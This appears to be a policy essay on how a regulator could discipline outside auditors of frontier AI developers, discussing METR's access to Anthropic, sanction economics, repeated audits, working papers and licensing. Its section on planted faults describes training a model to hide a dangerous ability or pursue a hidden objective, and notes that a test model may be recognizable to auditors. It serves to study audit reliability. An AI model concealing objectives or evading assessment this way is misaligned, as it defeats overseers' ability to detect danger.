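A regulator that waits for a disaster before investigating auditors may never get a case. Six developers audited twice a year would produce 36 audits in three years. If each audit had a 2% chance of missing a fault that later did visible harm, the chance of no such failure in those three years would be 48%. In that case, auditors would learn nothing about how the regulator treats poor work, and the regulator would get no practice in investigating it.

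Even known types of failure can go undetected for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents that arose from a faulty set-up in tests built by an outside partner. One happened in January 2026, and an initial search of roughly 141,000 records missed it. Anthropic found it in August, while assembling records to share with METR. An outside reviewer's request can therefore lead a developer to find a fault before the reviewer has read anything, if the developer has kept the records.

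### Access on the developer's terms

Every audit system in Raji and colleagues' survey had some way to give auditors access to confidential information. AI auditors mostly get this access by agreement with the developer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

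UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is so far the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

The new terms mean METR is no longer subject to a veto, but Anthropic still decides whether to grant them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, including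 by holding no equity in the company they evaluate, but social ties are harder to restrict by contract.

Auditors' dependence on developers makes them harder to discipline. An auditor that missed a fault can blame the developer for withholding evidence, and the regulator can't judge that excuse without knowing what the auditor asked for. An auditor that demands more evidence to satisfy the regulator also risks losing its invitation. The developer can withdraw access the same day, while the regulator may take years to penalize leniency or never do so.

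### Few auditors and the threat of revocation

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, as saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. A team of six that also designs its own tests will leave much of a developer's internal record unread, and a regulator could not fairly treat every unread file as negligence.

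The supply of auditors is growing. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with other organisations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But more funding does not quickly increase the number of people who understand both the models and how tests of them go wrong. A consulting firm may also hope to sell the developer other services.

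Because there are so few AI auditors, a regulator may not dare to use its heaviest penalty. BF Borgers' clients could turn to other accounting firms, and dozens of medical-device assessors stayed in business during Europe's shortage. But nobody else currently has the access needed to replace METR if it lost the right to do the most intrusive reviews of Anthropic.

The economic model gives an idea of what this reluctance costs. In the earlier example, an auditor saves $400,000 by working carelessly and stands to lose $5 million, of which $3 million is the value of its licence. If the regulator would really revoke in only one proven case in five, the expected loss is

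$2 million + (0.2 × $3 million) = $2.6 million

To deter careless work, careless auditors must be about 15 percentage points more likely to be sanctioned than careful ones ($0.4 million ÷ $2.6 million), up from 8. Suppose, as before, that the regulator examines 40% of audits and wrongly sanctions 10% of the careful ones it examines. It must then sanction 48% of the careless audits it examines, up from 30%. If vague standards led it to wrongly sanction 25% of the careful audits it examines, it would have to sanction 63% of the careless ones.

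The obstacles therefore reinforce one another. Scarcity makes the penalty smaller in practice, so the regulator has to identify careless work more reliably, but the lack of standards prevents it from doing so.

### Repeating a sample of audits

The Gujarat trial showed that repeat measurements can reveal a lot when a second team can sample the same waste water. To repeat an AI audit, the second team would need the same model version and the same access, so the developer would have to preserve that version and cooperate twice. With a dozen major audits a year, repeating one in five would mean two or three repeats, which is affordable but too few to rank auditors.

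The regulator would also have to decide which tests to run. Repeating the first auditor's tests with the same settings shows whether the auditor ran them and reported the results honestly. Running different tests of the same claim shows whether the conclusion holds. Failing the first check suggests misconduct, while failing the second may only mean that the field's methods give different results. A regulator could reasonably fine an auditor for failing the first check and use failures on the second to improve its standards.

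Auditors do not always publish enough for someone else to repeat their work. Cotra notes that METR's report on an incident at Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code. A regulator could require auditors to submit their prompts and code confidentially.

### Planted faults

A regulator could also test auditors with faults it already knows about. A developer might train a version of a model to hide a dangerous ability, or remove some records of failed safety tests, and the regulator would check whether the auditor noticed. Marks and colleagues tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

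Planting faults measures an audit's detection rate, which matters most for interpreting a clean report. Redwood Research argues that an alignment assessment is evidence of safety only if it reliably detects misalignment. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to about 4%, even though the two clean reports might look identical.

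The number of planted faults matters because even careful auditors miss some. Suppose a careful auditor finds each fault with 80% probability and a careless one with 40%, and the regulator sanctions anyone who finds fewer than three out of five. The regulator would then sanction 6% of careful auditors and 68% of careless ones, a gap of 62 percentage points. If it tested one audit in four this way, the gap across all audits would be just under 16 points, barely meeting the 15-point requirement. With a single planted fault, the gap across all audits would be only 10 points.

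These figures depend on two doubtful assumptions, that the auditor finds each fault independently of the others and that it does not know which audits contain planted faults. An auditor who misses one fault for lack of a technique will probably miss similar ones, and a model with a planted fault may behave oddly enough for the auditor to recognize the test. Faults that arise naturally could also be harder to find than any that people know how to plant. An auditor's score is therefore more useful for comparing auditors than for estimating how many real faults the auditor misses.

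Planting faults to test an auditor requires the developer's help, and a developer that wanted to keep a lenient auditor could make the faults obvious or warn the auditor in advance. The regulator or a second auditor should therefore choose the faults.

### Working papers

Working papers record what an auditor did, what it found and why it reached its conclusion. For AI audits, they could also record each test's exact settings, every request for access and the developer's answer. A regulator could then distinguish an auditor that was refused the training records from one that never asked for them. It could judge whether an auditor was careless from the decisions the auditor made at the time, without knowing whether the model later caused harm.

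Some reviewers already publish part of this information. In its review of the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the private evidence it had received, which included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews and described how they differed. Readers can therefore see whether a reviewer softened its criticism after hearing from the developer.

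Auditors can falsify their working papers, as BF Borgers did, and even well-kept files do not prove that an auditor used good judgement. Records held by two parties are harder to fake. If an auditor reports 2,000 test runs, the developer's logs should show about 2,000, and a regulator can easily compare the two. This check fails if the developer and the auditor collude, but it would catch an auditor who invented results without the developer's help.

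### Partial suspension

A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that still leaves developers with an auditor, such as the partial restrictions European authorities can place on notified bodies.

In the worked example, suppose the regulator still revokes in one proven case in five, and in the other four suspends the auditor from part of its work, which costs the auditor $1 million. The expected loss rises to $2 million + (0.2 × $3 million) + (0.8 × $1 million) = $3.4 million. The required gap between careless and careful auditors falls from 15 percentage points to about 12. Partial suspension recovers nearly half of the deterrence lost through the regulator's reluctance to revoke.

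Suspending an auditor from one area of work works less well for specialists. An organisation that does only biosecurity testing loses all its work when the regulator suspends it from that area, and there may be only one or two others able to replace it. The regulator could let such an auditor finish its current work under a second auditor's supervision and charge it for the cost.

### Sanctions on lead auditors

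Barring only the person who led a careless audit would preserve most of the organisation's capacity, but it requires somebody to have been clearly in charge. Even METR's reports vary in whom they name. Its October review names three contributors, while its November review names only the organisation. Requiring one person to sign each report would take little effort and would give that person a reason to insist on enough time and access.

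But a ban on auditing may do little harm to AI auditors, because people who can evaluate frontier models can also work for the companies that build them. Many sanctioned partners of Big Four firms made a similar move into finance jobs. Personal penalties might also drive careful people away from the hardest audits, where an honest auditor is most likely to miss something. Limiting these penalties to dishonesty and to reporting tests the auditor never ran would reduce that risk.

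### Accreditation, licensing and the state of the science

Brundage and colleagues propose that the "auditor of auditors" be a non-profit body. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the body could update them at the pace of the private sector. Brundage and colleagues also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. They would give auditors legal protection for work done in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices. A careless auditor could then lose its protection from lawsuits but could keep working.

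Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to licensing. One reason, found in their history of the field, is that outsiders with no official status found some of the most important faults. The Algorithmic Justice League, for example, exposed the gap in the US government's facial recognition tests with an audit called *Gender Shades*. A strict licensing law might have kept such people out. The drawback of accreditation is that losing it may do an auditor little harm, as with California's voluntary IVO status.

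Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there is no agreement yet on how large the risk of losing control of AI is or how well current precautions work. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators' competence, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators.

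If auditors published their evidence, careless work would hurt their reputations, and no regulator would have to define carelessness. This approach depends on other experts having time to read long technical reports, and it fails where the most important evidence is secret, as it was in METR's November review. A regulator with access to the full reports could check that evidence, so publication and regulation complement each other more than the debate suggests.

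The immaturity of the science also matters less for some duties than for others. A regulator can check whether an auditor ran the tests it described, disclosed who paid it or protected a developer's secrets without a theory of misalignment. Protecting secrets is a practical concern, since METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A regulator could enforce these duties now and hold off punishing missed faults until tests with planted faults and repeated audits have shown how many a careful auditor misses.
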